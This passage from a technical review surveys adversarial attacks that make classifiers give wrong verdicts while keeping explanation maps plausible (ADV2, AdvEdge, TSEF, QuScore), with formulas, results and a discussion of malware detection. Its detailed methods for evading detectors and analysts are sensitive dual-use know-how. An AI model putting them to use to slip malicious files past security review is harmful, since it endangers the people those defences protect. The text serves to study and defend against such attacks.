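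Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to occur in most non-trivial models. It disappears if the inputs with the desired verdict form a convex region, as they do for a linear detector. In one of their tests, a program rejects profile photos that have too little contrast between the person and the background. On one rejected photo, the gradient methods, LIME and SHAP all returned a flat map, although a darker background would have been enough to get the photo accepted.

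An analyst with a suspicious file similarly needs to know which change would turn "benign" back into "malicious". In the three-feature example, the gradient shows this. Its map $(0, 0, -3.5)$ omits the malicious features but shows that $c$ alone keeps the verdict benign, and removing $c$ brings the score back to 2.5. However, an interpreter that always identifies such a change may give very different maps for two nearly identical, unmanipulated files, so a sudden change in the map does not prove an attack.

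Boopathy and colleagues recommend stable maps as a defence against wrong verdicts. This can be consistent with the dilemma, despite the apparent contradiction, because the outcome depends on how stable the maps are compared with the margin. Suppose the interpreter is complete and, for both classes, the maps of all inputs within some radius of $x$ differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance. If the margin at $x$ is larger than $2\varepsilon$, no attack within that radius can flip the verdict, since a flip would require $D$ to exceed $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the margin is too small or the interpreter is not complete, the guarantee no longer holds and the dilemma returns. The additive detector with a gradient map is the extreme case, since three harmless features flip its verdict even though its explanation is perfectly stable.

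## Attacks with full access to the model: images and time series

The bounds in the previous section allow an input to have both a wrong verdict and a harmless-looking map, but they don't show that anyone can find such an input. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called ADV2 to find them and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020. The later attacks in this section are either modifications of ADV2 or alternatives to it.

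Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with white-box access to both the classifier and the interpreter, including all their parameters. They call this assumption conservative but realistic, because an attacker who can only send queries may be able to train a substitute classifier and derive an interpreter from it. They left the query-only case for later work.

### One objective with two losses

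The attacker starts from an image $x$ and picks a class $c_t$ and a map $m_t$. ADV2 then looks for an altered image $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*}\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x^*), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{int}}\big(m(x^*), m_t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x^*-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The prediction loss $\ell_{\text{prd}}$ is $-\log f_{c_t}(x^*)$, which approaches 0 as the classifier's probability for the chosen class approaches 1. The interpretation loss $\ell_{\text{int}}$ is the squared Euclidean distance between the map of the altered image and the chosen map $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. For an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker sets $m_t$ to the map of the original image.

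Writing $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ for the two losses together, each step is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x \ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

This is the PGD update applied to the combined loss, where the step $\alpha$ is one brightness level and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects the image back to within the limit. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run several hundred steps of PGD first and then add the map term to the loss.

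### Four interpreters, four attacks

To take a step, the attacker has to know how a small change in each pixel affects the map. How easy this is to work out depends on the interpreter.

Class activation maps are easy to attack. They come straight from the classifier's own layers, so the attacker can differentiate them like any other network output. Zhang and colleagues used the update above without changes.

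With gradient saliency, the map is itself a gradient, and the attacker needs the gradient of that. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces. Within a piece the slope is constant, so a tiny change to the image leaves the map as it was, and at the border between two pieces the map jumps. An attacker who follows the gradient finds flat ground everywhere. (Strictly, this holds for the raw scores. Turning them into probabilities adds some curvature, but no information about where the jumps are.)

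The remedy is to replace the slope of each ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z<0\\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z\ge 0\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant such as $10^{-4}$. This function is close to the true slope except within a few hundredths of zero, and it is never flat. The replacement affects only the attacker's calculations, and the attacked classifier keeps its ordinary ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues also softened the target labels, because a classifier that becomes completely certain partway through the attack gives no gradient for the prediction loss either.

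RTS, the separately trained network that draws a mask in one pass, uses an encoder to extract features from the image and a second part to turn them into the map. The attacker can differentiate both parts, yet the plain update often failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which has so much influence that the final map alone gives the search too little guidance. They added a third loss that pulls the encoder's output for the altered image towards its output for the target class.

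Because MASK solves an optimisation problem for each image, the attacker faces one optimisation inside another, which is called a bilevel problem:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x, m_*(x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m;x)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is MASK's own objective. Solving the inner problem again after every change to the image would take too long, so ADV2 alternates. It first holds the image still and improves the current mask $m$ by gradient steps on $\ell_{\text{map}}$. It then changes the image to lower

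$$\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x,\; m - \xi\nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m;x)\big)$$

which scores the image by the mask that one further step of size $\xi$ would produce. The current mask is just a list of numbers, and changing the image does nothing to it. The next step of the mask does depend on the image, and that gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Because this running estimate drifts away from what MASK would really return, ADV2 replaces it with the true map every 50 rounds.

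Fooling the explanation as well as the classifier takes extra time. *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022) reports that ADV2 took about 9 seconds per image against RTS and 189 seconds against MASK on one classifier.

### Results on photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV2 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, they drew 1,000 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and assigned each photograph a random target class.

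ADV2 forced the target class in 100% of attempts against six of the eight pairs of classifier and interpreter. Against the other two pairs, which used MASK, it succeeded in 98% of attempts on ResNet-50 and 96% on DenseNet-169. The average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98. PGD succeeded every time. These success rates cover only the classifier's verdict. The table covers the maps separately, giving the average L1 distance per pixel between the maps of the altered and original images.

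| Interpreter | ResNet-50: PGD | ResNet-50: ADV2 | DenseNet-169: PGD | DenseNet-169: ADV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Class activation map | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of more than 60% for every interpreter, but the rounded DenseNet-169 figures for gradient saliency give about 55%.

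They also measured overlap by thresholding each map to get a highlighted region, then dividing the area two regions share by the total area they cover. Attacked maps scored above 0.5 on average for every interpreter, and above 0.9 for RTS. A score of 0.5 means that two regions of equal size share two thirds of their area. For MASK on ResNet-50, ADV2 scored 0.65 and PGD 0.21, equivalent to equal-sized regions sharing 79% and 35% of their area.

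Zhang and colleagues treat any map that scores above 0.5 as plausible. They took this threshold from object detection, where it is conventionally used to judge whether a predicted box counts as a hit, so it is not evidence of what a person would accept. An average can also hide individual failures, and they do not report the share of images that met both goals at once, which a defender would most want to know.

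In the skin-lesion test described in the first section, they attacked a classifier that had come second in a 2018 competition to sort images into seven diseases, with an accuracy of 82.27%. The overlap with the original maps was above 0.62 for all four interpreters. The average distance fell from 0.25 under PGD to 0.06 for class activation maps, and from 0.15 to 0.02 for RTS.

ADV2 can also work by distorting an image instead of slightly changing its brightness. Zhang and colleagues built a second version on StAdv, an attack that shifts the positions of pixels slightly. This version also kept the maps much closer to the originals than StAdv alone did, although MASK resisted it better than the other interpreters did.

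### Choosing the verdict and the map separately

Keeping the original map might be easy if the interpreter mostly highlights the main object in a picture whatever the classifier's verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore used target maps that had nothing to do with the picture. For each image, they chose a random target class and drew a rectangle or circle of random size, position and angle as the target map.

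On ResNet-50, the attack forced the wrong class in 99% of attempts against MASK and 100% against the other three interpreters. It also moved the explanation maps toward the patch. For class activation maps, the average distance was 0.04 to the patch and 0.50 to the original map. The distances were 0.07 and 0.49 for RTS, and 0.15 and 0.42 for MASK. Gradient saliency was harder to steer, at 0.10 from the patch and 0.16 from the original.

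In another test, the target map came from a real photograph of a third class, so the classifier assigned the image to one class while its map matched an image from another. The attack again forced the chosen class every time. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a malware author copying the map of an ordinary benign app. The malware author's task may be easier in one respect, because the desired verdict and the copied map both correspond to the benign class.

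An interpreter describes only part of what drives the classifier, so an attacker can change the verdict through the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this weakness the prediction-interpretation gap. They suggest that each method captures a single aspect of the classifier: gradient saliency uses only gradients, MASK uses inputs and outputs but not what happens between them, and class activation maps use mainly what happens in between. As evidence, they report that an input built against one interpreter seldom deceives another (see the next section) and that some interpreters resist attack better than others.

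The patch test is good evidence that the gap exists, but the explanation for the gap is less certain. Once trained, RTS doesn't use the classifier, so an attacker has to fool two separate networks that take the same image as input. Success against both is weak evidence about how faithfully RTS describes the classifier on ordinary images. Class activation maps, by contrast, reuse the classifier's own last layers, yet the attack steered them more precisely than any other kind of map. A close connection to the classifier evidently doesn't protect an interpreter. The coarseness of the grid may matter more, because the attacker has few map values to control and about 150,000 pixel values to do it with.

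Gradient saliency had the lowest overlap scores under attack. Zhang and colleagues reason that the attack uses the gradient to change the verdict and can't easily keep that same gradient unchanged. Their Proposition 1 formalizes a version of this argument for integrated gradients. But plain PGD had changed saliency maps less than the others, so the attack had less change to undo, which partly explains its smaller gain.

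### Feature squeezing

A defender might look for signs of tampering in the image itself instead of relying on the map. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of shades or smoothing out local detail, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. Simplification often removes tiny, carefully placed changes, so a large difference between the predictions suggests an attack. The table shows the share of attacked images that each kind of squeezing detected on ResNet-50.

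| Squeezing method | PGD | ADV2 on MASK | ADV2 on MASK, adapted | ADV2 on RTS | ADV2 on RTS, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit colour | 92.3% | 84.1% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 29.4% |
| 3-bit colour | 72.7% | 89.2% | 35.9% | 88.3% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 29.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ADV2 and PGD are about equally detectable overall, but under 3-bit colour and non-local smoothing, the detector caught ADV2 between 16 and 23 percentage points more often than PGD. Inputs that must fool both a classifier and an interpreter may be easier to disrupt, although one classifier and two interpreters are weak evidence for a general rule.

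The advantage mostly disappeared when the attacker knew about the detector. Against smoothing, Zhang and colleagues added a loss for any difference between the classifications of the altered image before and after smoothing. Against colour reduction, they first found an attack that worked in the reduced colours and then searched for a full-colour image that the classifier treated the same way. Detection fell to between 3.4% and 51.7%. The overlap of the maps barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS.

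Detectors usually fail against an attacker who has planned for them. Here, adding one term to the attack's objective cut the detection rate from 99% to 3.4%, a drop large enough to matter when reading any claim of detection in this field. These rates are for one squeezing method at a time, though, and an attacker facing several together would have to satisfy all of them.

### Moving the noise to the edges

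ADV2 spreads its changes over the whole picture, including smooth areas such as sky, where noise is easiest to see. In *AdvEdge*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues proposed concentrating them on edges, where brightness shifts sharply. They expanded this work in their 2022 paper.

AdvEdge computes an edge weight for every pixel with a standard image filter and multiplies each step of the attack by it:

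$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(i)} - E(x)\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x \ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

Pixels on strong edges get most of the change, and flat areas get little. AdvEdge+ makes the weights binary, so pixels with a weight of 0.1 or less don't change. The papers say the changes fall on edges inside the region that the interpreter highlights, but in the formula the weight depends only on the picture, and the interpreter affects the changes only through the loss.

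The restriction costs the attacker almost nothing. On 1,000 photographs, with the same four interpreters and the same two classifier designs as in Zhang's study, both variants forced the target class every time when built on PGD. Built on StAdv or on C&W, an attack that penalises the size of the change instead of capping it, they still succeeded in at least 94% of attempts. A standard measure of image similarity showed less visible noise than ADV2 for the PGD and C&W versions, and more for StAdv. (The shorter paper reports complete success on 10,000 images. Its dataset contains exactly 10,000, so that figure can't be limited to images the classifier had first labelled correctly, as the paper says it is.)

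Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran ADV2 for comparison, using the code of Zhang's team. The attacks flipped the verdicts as reliably as before, but with much lower confidence in the wrong class. On ResNet-50, that confidence averaged 0.927 for attacks on gradient saliency and 0.553 for attacks on class activation maps, compared with 0.99 and 1.0 in the original study. The shorter paper attributes the gap to differences in data and models. The length of the search may also have contributed, since these runs stopped after 300 steps, while Zhang's settings allowed 800 to 1,200.

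The attack also had less control over the maps in the rerun. When ADV2 targeted class activation maps, their average distance from the original maps was 0.063, close to the 0.05 in the original study. For MASK it was 0.545, compared with the 0.09 Zhang and colleagues reported. The two teams may have scaled their maps differently, but that wouldn't affect comparisons within the rerun. There, images built to deceive the class activation map disturbed MASK's maps slightly less (0.523) than images built to deceive MASK. So in these runs, the bilevel attack changed the classification without controlling the map. AdvEdge+ reduced the MASK distance to 0.482, its largest improvement with PGD, but reduced the distance for class activation maps by only 0.001.

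The PGD version of ADV2 has worked well against class activation maps but much less well against MASK, the interpreter that required the most elaborate attack. Even with full access to the model, an attacker has to tune the method and allow it time to run.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also describe two cases where the joint attacks fail. In one, the original map is scattered over the whole picture, which leaves no compact region to reproduce. In the other, the image is near the border between two classes, so a slight change can shift the classifier's attention, and the map with it, to a different object. The mathematical bounds suggested that an attacker should prefer inputs the classifier was already unsure about, because their maps need to change least. These failures show that a map can still change a lot even when the required change is small.

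### Time series

Security tools read data such as network telemetry, the stream of measurements like packet sizes and delays that a monitoring system collects. Time series, which record a quantity over time, are closer to this data than photographs are. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) applied the joint attack to time series with a method called TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler).

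A believable explanation of a time series usually points to one short stretch, such as a single abnormal heartbeat. An ordinary attack nudges every point in the recording, and the researchers prove that this tends to smear the map. Let $\Omega$ be the stretch that the attacker wants highlighted and $d$ the total number of values. After one step of size $\varepsilon$ that targets only the verdict, the expected attribution outside $\Omega$ satisfies

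$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\notin\Omega}\big|a_i(\tilde x)\big|\Big] \ge c\,\varepsilon\,\big(d-|\Omega|\big)$$

for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $d$. Each outside point gains only a little, but there are many of them.

The theorem assumes much of its conclusion. It requires a fixed share of the outside points to react to the step at no less than a fixed average rate, and the growth with $d$ follows almost directly from that. It also applies only to a single step that ignores the map. ADV2 changed every pixel in a photograph and, in the original study, still kept the maps close. The theorem is a reason to try a more targeted attack, but it doesn't rule out the simpler one.

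TSEF separates the question of where to change the recording from the question of how. It first learns a selector $s$, with values between 0 and 1, by testing which parts of the signal would bring both goals closer if they were suppressed. Two penalties keep the selection small and unbroken. It then takes the selected part, splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, rescales each frequency by a filter $q$, and puts the result back:

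$$\tilde x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(s\odot x)\odot q\big) + (1-s)\odot x$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The filter can remove a frequency, leave it unchanged or at most double it, so the attack alters trends and rhythms rather than adding scattered noise as PGD would. TSEF repeats the two stages 100 times. Each value can change by at most 10% of its recording's range, a looser limit than the 3% that Zhang and colleagues allowed for pixels.

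The researchers used six datasets. Three are synthetic, so the stretch that determines the class is known exactly. In LowVar, it is a quiet interval in one of two channels. In the two SeqComb datasets, it is a combination of rising and falling segments, in a single channel in one dataset and across four in the other. The other three datasets contain recordings of heartbeats (ECG), movements measured by body-worn sensors (PAM) and brain activity (Epilepsy). The interpreters were integrated gradients and two methods designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++, which learn masks. The main classifier was a transformer.

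The table gives results for TimeX++. The first number in each cell is how often the attack forced the target class. The second is how well the map agrees with the reference stretch, where 1 means the map ranks every point inside the stretch above every point outside it. For PAM and Epilepsy, which have no known correct explanation, the reference is the highest-ranked tenth of points in the map of the unaltered recording.

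| Dataset | Random noise | PGD | ADV2, adapted | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 1.4% / 0.786 | 84.6% / 0.258 | 79.5% / 0.617 | 84.8% / 0.845 |
| SeqComb, one channel | 2.7% / 0.471 | 50.2% / 0.465 | 46.8% / 0.533 | 56.8% / 0.577 |
| SeqComb, four channels | 9.0% / 0.452 | 74.5% / 0.484 | 73.5% / 0.630 | 78.9% / 0.661 |
| ECG | 9.3% / 0.636 | 94.6% / 0.639 | 93.5% / 0.705 | 95.1% / 0.713 |
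| PAM | – | 59.7% / 0.696 | 58.5% / 0.820 | 61.4% / 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | – | 19.1% / 0.658 | 19.0% / 0.837 | 19.9% / 0.912 |

TSEF has the best agreement in every row and fools the classifier no less often. Its lead over ADV2 in agreement is large on LowVar and slight on the heartbeats. The LowVar lead shrank when the classifier was TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained model. Both attacks forced the target class there in 99.9% of attempts, with agreement scores of 0.795 for TSEF and 0.776 for ADV2.

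The random-noise column serves as a baseline for the others, because noise rarely changes the verdict and its agreement score shows roughly how well a lightly disturbed map scores. Against that baseline, PGD badly damages the map on LowVar, but on both SeqComb sets and on ECG, its maps agree with the true explanation about as well as the noisy ones do. The maps on those three datasets would not have warned an analyst who knew which stretch should matter, even though the attacker made no effort to protect them. Comparing them with the same recording's clean map might still have revealed a change, because two maps can differ from each other and be equally far from the true explanation.

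Noise also gets an agreement score even though it almost never succeeds, so the averages must include failed attempts. This matters most for Epilepsy, where the attacker tries to turn a seizure into "no seizure". Four in five attempts fail whichever attack is used, so the score of 0.912 may mainly describe recordings that the classifier still labelled correctly. As with ADV2, the paper does not report how often the same input fooled both the classifier and its explanation.

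The researchers also tested a harder task on LowVar, in which the attack had to preserve the clean input's whole explanation map. TSEF forced the target class in 88.4% of attempts with an agreement of 0.834, while PGD did so in 85.7% with an agreement of 0.254. Integrated gradients were harder to control than the mask methods. On LowVar, TSEF's agreement was 0.545 for integrated gradients and 0.845 for TimeX++.

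The attacker faces a trade-off, because success rose and agreement fell as the researchers gave the verdict more weight. On the four-channel SeqComb data, agreement fell by only about 0.01 when the weight increased a hundredfold. Removing the method's selector reduced success on the same data from 78.9% to 49.1%, and removing its frequency filter reduced it to 67.8%.

TSEF needs gradients from both the classifier and the interpreter, which excludes sampling-based interpreters such as LIME and the sampling version of SHAP.

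### From signals to files and traffic

None of these experiments used a security dataset. They show that, for several kinds of classifier, there are inputs that produce both a wrong verdict and an explanation map of the attacker's choosing, and that an attacker who knows everything about the system can often find them. They don't show whether a working malicious file can be such an input, and the way these attacks change inputs makes that question hard to answer.

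Each step of ADV2 shifts nearly every input value slightly up or down. This works for pixels but not for the Android features described earlier, because an app either requests a permission or it doesn't. The attacker would have to round each feature to present or absent, which may undo the attack's effect on both the verdict and the map. Many of the shifts would also point towards removing calls that the malware needs to run. Pierazzi's other constraints apply as well.

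Network traffic has similar limits. TSEF can raise or lower any part of a recording within its budget. A program that sends stolen data can pad or delay its packets, but it can't shrink a packet below the size of its contents or make it arrive before it was sent. It also can't control the other traffic on the network, which affects many of the detector's measurements.

Malware gives the attacker more freedom than images do in one respect. ADV2 changes each pixel by at most eight brightness levels so that people looking at the photograph won't notice the noise. Nobody inspects an app's feature vector that way, so an attacker who can add harmless code could switch dozens of features from 0 to 1, a far larger change than any ADV2 makes to a pixel.

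## Attacks without access to the model: transfer and repeated queries

ADV2 and TSEF need access to the internals of both the classifier and the interpreter. A real malware author usually has neither. The author may not know which classifier or interpreter the defender runs, and may get only the classifier's scores, only its verdicts or no response at all. Even an author who guesses the interpreter correctly may never see its maps, because they appear on an analyst's screen.

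In each study, the attacker has some information about the defender's system. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the classifier completely but has prepared for a different interpreter from the one the defender runs. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Dual Black-box Adversarial Attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions. QuScore, from Abdukhamidov's group, uses the classifier's scores and has no access to the defender's maps, but its tests let the attacker prepare for the kind of interpreter the defender runs. All three studies use images. Kuppa and Le-Khac's black-box attack uses security data and is discussed with the later tests on such data.

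### Preparing for the wrong interpreter

Zhang and colleagues took ADV2 images built against one interpreter on ResNet-50 and computed the images' maps with the other three. The table shows the average distance per pixel between the altered image's map and the original's, so lower is better for the attacker. Rows show the interpreter the attacker targeted, and columns show the one the defender runs.

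| Attack built for | Class activation map | Gradient saliency | RTS | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| RTS | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| MASK | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| No interpreter (PGD) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The useful comparisons are within a column. If the defender uses class activation maps, an attack built for them leaves a distance of 0.05. An attack built for gradient saliency leaves 0.24, slightly worse for the attacker than the 0.22 of PGD, which isn't designed to affect the maps. The attacker's worst guess is to build the attack for MASK when the defender uses RTS, which leaves a distance of 0.74. Because RTS maps are nearly all-or-nothing, this means that about three quarters of the picture switched between highlighted and not highlighted. An analyst who had the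 original map would almost certainly notice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between interpreters seems low. The table includes twelve cases in which images built for one interpreter were tested on another. Six did better than PGD, one tied with it and five did worse. In all twelve, the distance was at least twice that of the direct attack in the same column. Images built for class activation maps did better than PGD on all three other interpreters, so an attacker who had to guess the interpreter for this classifier should have chosen class activation maps.

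By contrast, Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that AdvEdge inputs transfer between interpreters in most cases. Part of the disagreement may come from weak direct attacks, such as the one on MASK in their rerun of ADV2, because an attack that gains little from targeting the right interpreter has little to lose from targeting the wrong one.

### Working from decisions alone

An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions can't tell whether a small change helped until the decision flips. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack on classifiers, therefore works at the boundary between two classes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) describes the attack as alternating between a binary search for the boundary and a round of random sampling that estimates a gradient. Locating the boundary exactly takes many queries, and *ADBA* is a recent attempt to compare directions without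 doing so.

Zhan and colleagues describe their attack as the first on both classifier and interpreter in this setting. It forces a chosen wrong class while keeping the interpreter's map very similar to the original. The classifier's decisions contain no information about the map, so an attacker who sees only decisions needs another source of guidance, such as maps that the defender displays or an interpreter attached to a substitute model. Their abstract reports high success rates and high overlap scores for every combination of classifier and interpreter they tried, but gives no figures, search procedure or query counts. These results are some evidence that a joint attack can work without the classifier's scores.

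### Genetic search from a substitute model

The evidence on QuScore is much more detailed, though the papers reporting it overlap. Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues published the first version in 2022 as *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. Two papers followed in 2023, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* and *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, and a journal version, *Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning*, in 2025. The ImageNet query counts that recur across these papers match to the second decimal place, so they amount to one experiment.

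The attacker starts with full access to a substitute classifier, called the source, and to an interpreter attached to it. AdvEdge produces five altered images, called seeds, that fool both. The attacker submits the seeds to the real target and stops if it misclassifies any of them.

If all five fail, the genetic search begins. It picks two candidates at random and uses the target's class scores to find which is closer to a wrong verdict. It then builds a new candidate, taking each pixel's alteration from the better one with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the worse one. To add variety, it reverses the alteration at about one entry in 10,000. The new candidate replaces the worse one, and the search repeats until the target makes a mistake or the attacker has used 50,000 queries.

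The search never looks at a map. Its measure of progress is the classifier's error alone, and it stops at the first wrong verdict, whatever the explanation has become. The journal version describes this as optimising for both goals at once, but only the seeds do that. Any similarity between the maps comes from the seeds and survives the mixing. (The 2022 formula also sets every pixel's change to the full limit, up or down, which seems to discard AdvEdge's concentration of noise on edges.)

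Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169 as the source model. Each pixel could change by about as much as in ADV2. The ranges below cover two interpreters (gradient saliency and class activation maps) and both source models where both apply.

| Target | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 95% | 363–480 |
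| DenseNet-169 | 99–100% | 210–232 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 |
| VGG-19 | 100% | 158–180 |

On the smaller CIFAR images, the attack always succeeded and took 53 to 170 queries on average. The advertised average of 150 queries combines the datasets. For ImageNet alone, the average across the twelve combinations is about 263 queries.

The median was five queries in every case. Testing the seeds takes five queries, so for at least half of the images the genetic search never ran and the attack relied only on transfer from the substitute. The other images raised the average. Where Inception-V3 was most resistant, the overall average was 480 queries, which means the harder half averaged about 950. These averages must exclude failed attempts, because if 5% of attempts had run to 50,000 queries, those alone would have brought the average to 2,500.

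### How well the maps survived

Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared maps by computing the overlap of the highlighted regions at nine thresholds and averaging the results. They counted only images that had fooled the target, whereas the ADV2 and TSEF results don't separate the maps of successful attacks from those of failures. The median overlap was above 0.9 for gradient saliency. For class activation maps, it was also above 0.9 on ResNet and DenseNet but varied more on VGG and Inception.

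Comparing the attack with BASES, which also works from substitute models, shows what the map-aware seeds contribute. Both attacks had two substitutes and at most 500 queries per image.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | QuScore | 94% | 48 | 0.89 |
| Inception-V3 | BASES | 89% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| VGG-19 | QuScore | 93% | 26 | 0.84 |
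| VGG-19 | BASES | 91% | 2.1 | 0.35 |

BASES changes the classifier's verdict with two or three queries, but it also changes the explanation maps a lot. QuScore mostly preserves the maps but needs a few dozen queries. It did almost as well against Inception-V3 with 500 queries as with 50,000, so very long searches seem to add little.

I still expect these figures to overstate how well the attack would work against a malware detector, because they count any wrong class as a success. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, and a photograph misclassified as a similar breed will probably keep its explanation map. ADV2, by contrast, had to reach a randomly chosen class. Malware has only one wrong class to reach, benign, and that class may be very different from the original.

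The target's wrong verdicts also had low confidence, averaging between 0.41 and 0.55 on ImageNet, compared with at least 0.98 for ADV2 in the original study. A defender who sends low-confidence verdicts to an analyst would catch many of these inputs without needing the explanation map.

The substitutes were also unusually good. The threat model in the journal version assumes the attacker lacks the target's training data, but the source and target networks in the ImageNet tests were all standard models for the same public dataset. Vendors keep their malware collections and choice of features private, so seeds from a substitute built without them would probably succeed less often.

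There is a little evidence on transfer to a network that the attacker has never queried. Images that had fooled one target also fooled a different network 69% of the time on average, with a map overlap of about 0.9. Hardening the target helped more than cleaning the input did. Success stayed between 81% and 100% when the defender compressed, smoothed or resized images first, but fell to between 37% and 46% against two networks that had gone through adversarial training. (The journal version also reports 75% and 93% against two other hardened networks, with a limit of 1,000 queries, a median of 5 and averages of 685 and 566. These can't all be right. With a median of 5 and that limit, the average can't exceed about 503.)

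### Attackers who can see the map

Some products show explanations to their customers, who may include attackers. Two image attacks use this kind of access. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) presents AttaXAI, which needs the classifier's raw scores and the explanation map. It steers the map towards one the attacker has chosen, using evolution strategies, which try random variations and build on the most successful ones. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changes the explanation substantially in a single step, using only predictions and explanations.

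Both attacks leave the classifier's prediction unchanged, so neither gets malware past it. They show that an attacker can control an attribution map without seeing inside the model, provided the map is visible. An attacker with the same access could also search for a wrong verdict, though meeting both goals would presumably take more queries. A vendor that publishes attribution maps alongside its verdicts gives attackers the feedback that QuScore lacks.

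### Would a vendor's limits stop these attacks?

Suppose a vendor's online scanner accepts 100 files a day from each account. An attacker could submit the five seeds on the first day, but an average ImageNet search would take just under three days, and the harder half of the Inception-V3 searches would take nine to ten days. This limit would only slow a patient attacker, and extra accounts would weaken it.

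Delayed verdicts are a bigger obstacle because each new candidate depends on earlier results, so the attacker can't send all the queries at once. If each verdict took an hour, 950 queries would take about 40 days. During that time the attacker would be giving the vendor hundreds of near-identical copies of the malware, a risk that doesn't arise when submitting altered photographs.

Hiding the scores would hurt QuScore most, because its search can't rank candidates while they all come back as "malicious". But testing the seeds requires only a verdict, and in the image tests at least half of the attacks ended at that stage, before any search. Limits on queries and scores can therefore block the search without affecting transfer.

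Attacks on the classifier alone can also succeed with few queries on security data. Rajhans and Khawarev tested XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on features of phishing web addresses. Its accuracy on clean data was 98.1%. For each attack, they averaged accuracy as the allowed change grew from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Average accuracy was still 98.0% under ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the score, because a tree model's score is flat almost everywhere. It fell to 36.2% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 150 queries per input. Testing only with ZOO would therefore have made the model look safe. However, both attacks changed feature values directly, and many of the changes would not correspond to any real web address.

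All these limits assume that the vendor controls access. If the detector runs on the customer's own computer, an attacker can buy a copy, disconnect it from the network and query it as often as the hardware allows. I think this is the most serious weakness in any defence based on counting queries. Other attackers avoid queries. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) presents an attack on classifiers that match compiled functions, in which the attacker receives neither scores nor labels. The attacker alters a function so that the classifier mistakes it for another chosen function and no longer recognises the original. Success depends only on the classifier's answers, not on any explanation.

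The explanation is harder to test from outside than the verdict. A purchased copy may return verdicts without explanation maps, and the vendor's analysts may use an interpreter that the company doesn't release. The attacker can then confirm that a file passes as benign, but has to use a substitute to guess what the analyst will see.

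## Attacks on LIME and SHAP: changing the input or changing the model

LIME and SHAP query a classifier with altered copies of an input, which a dishonest developer of the classifier can exploit to manipulate their explanations. The best-known attacks on the two methods assume the attacker controls the classifier, so they don't show what a malware author can do by changing only the file.

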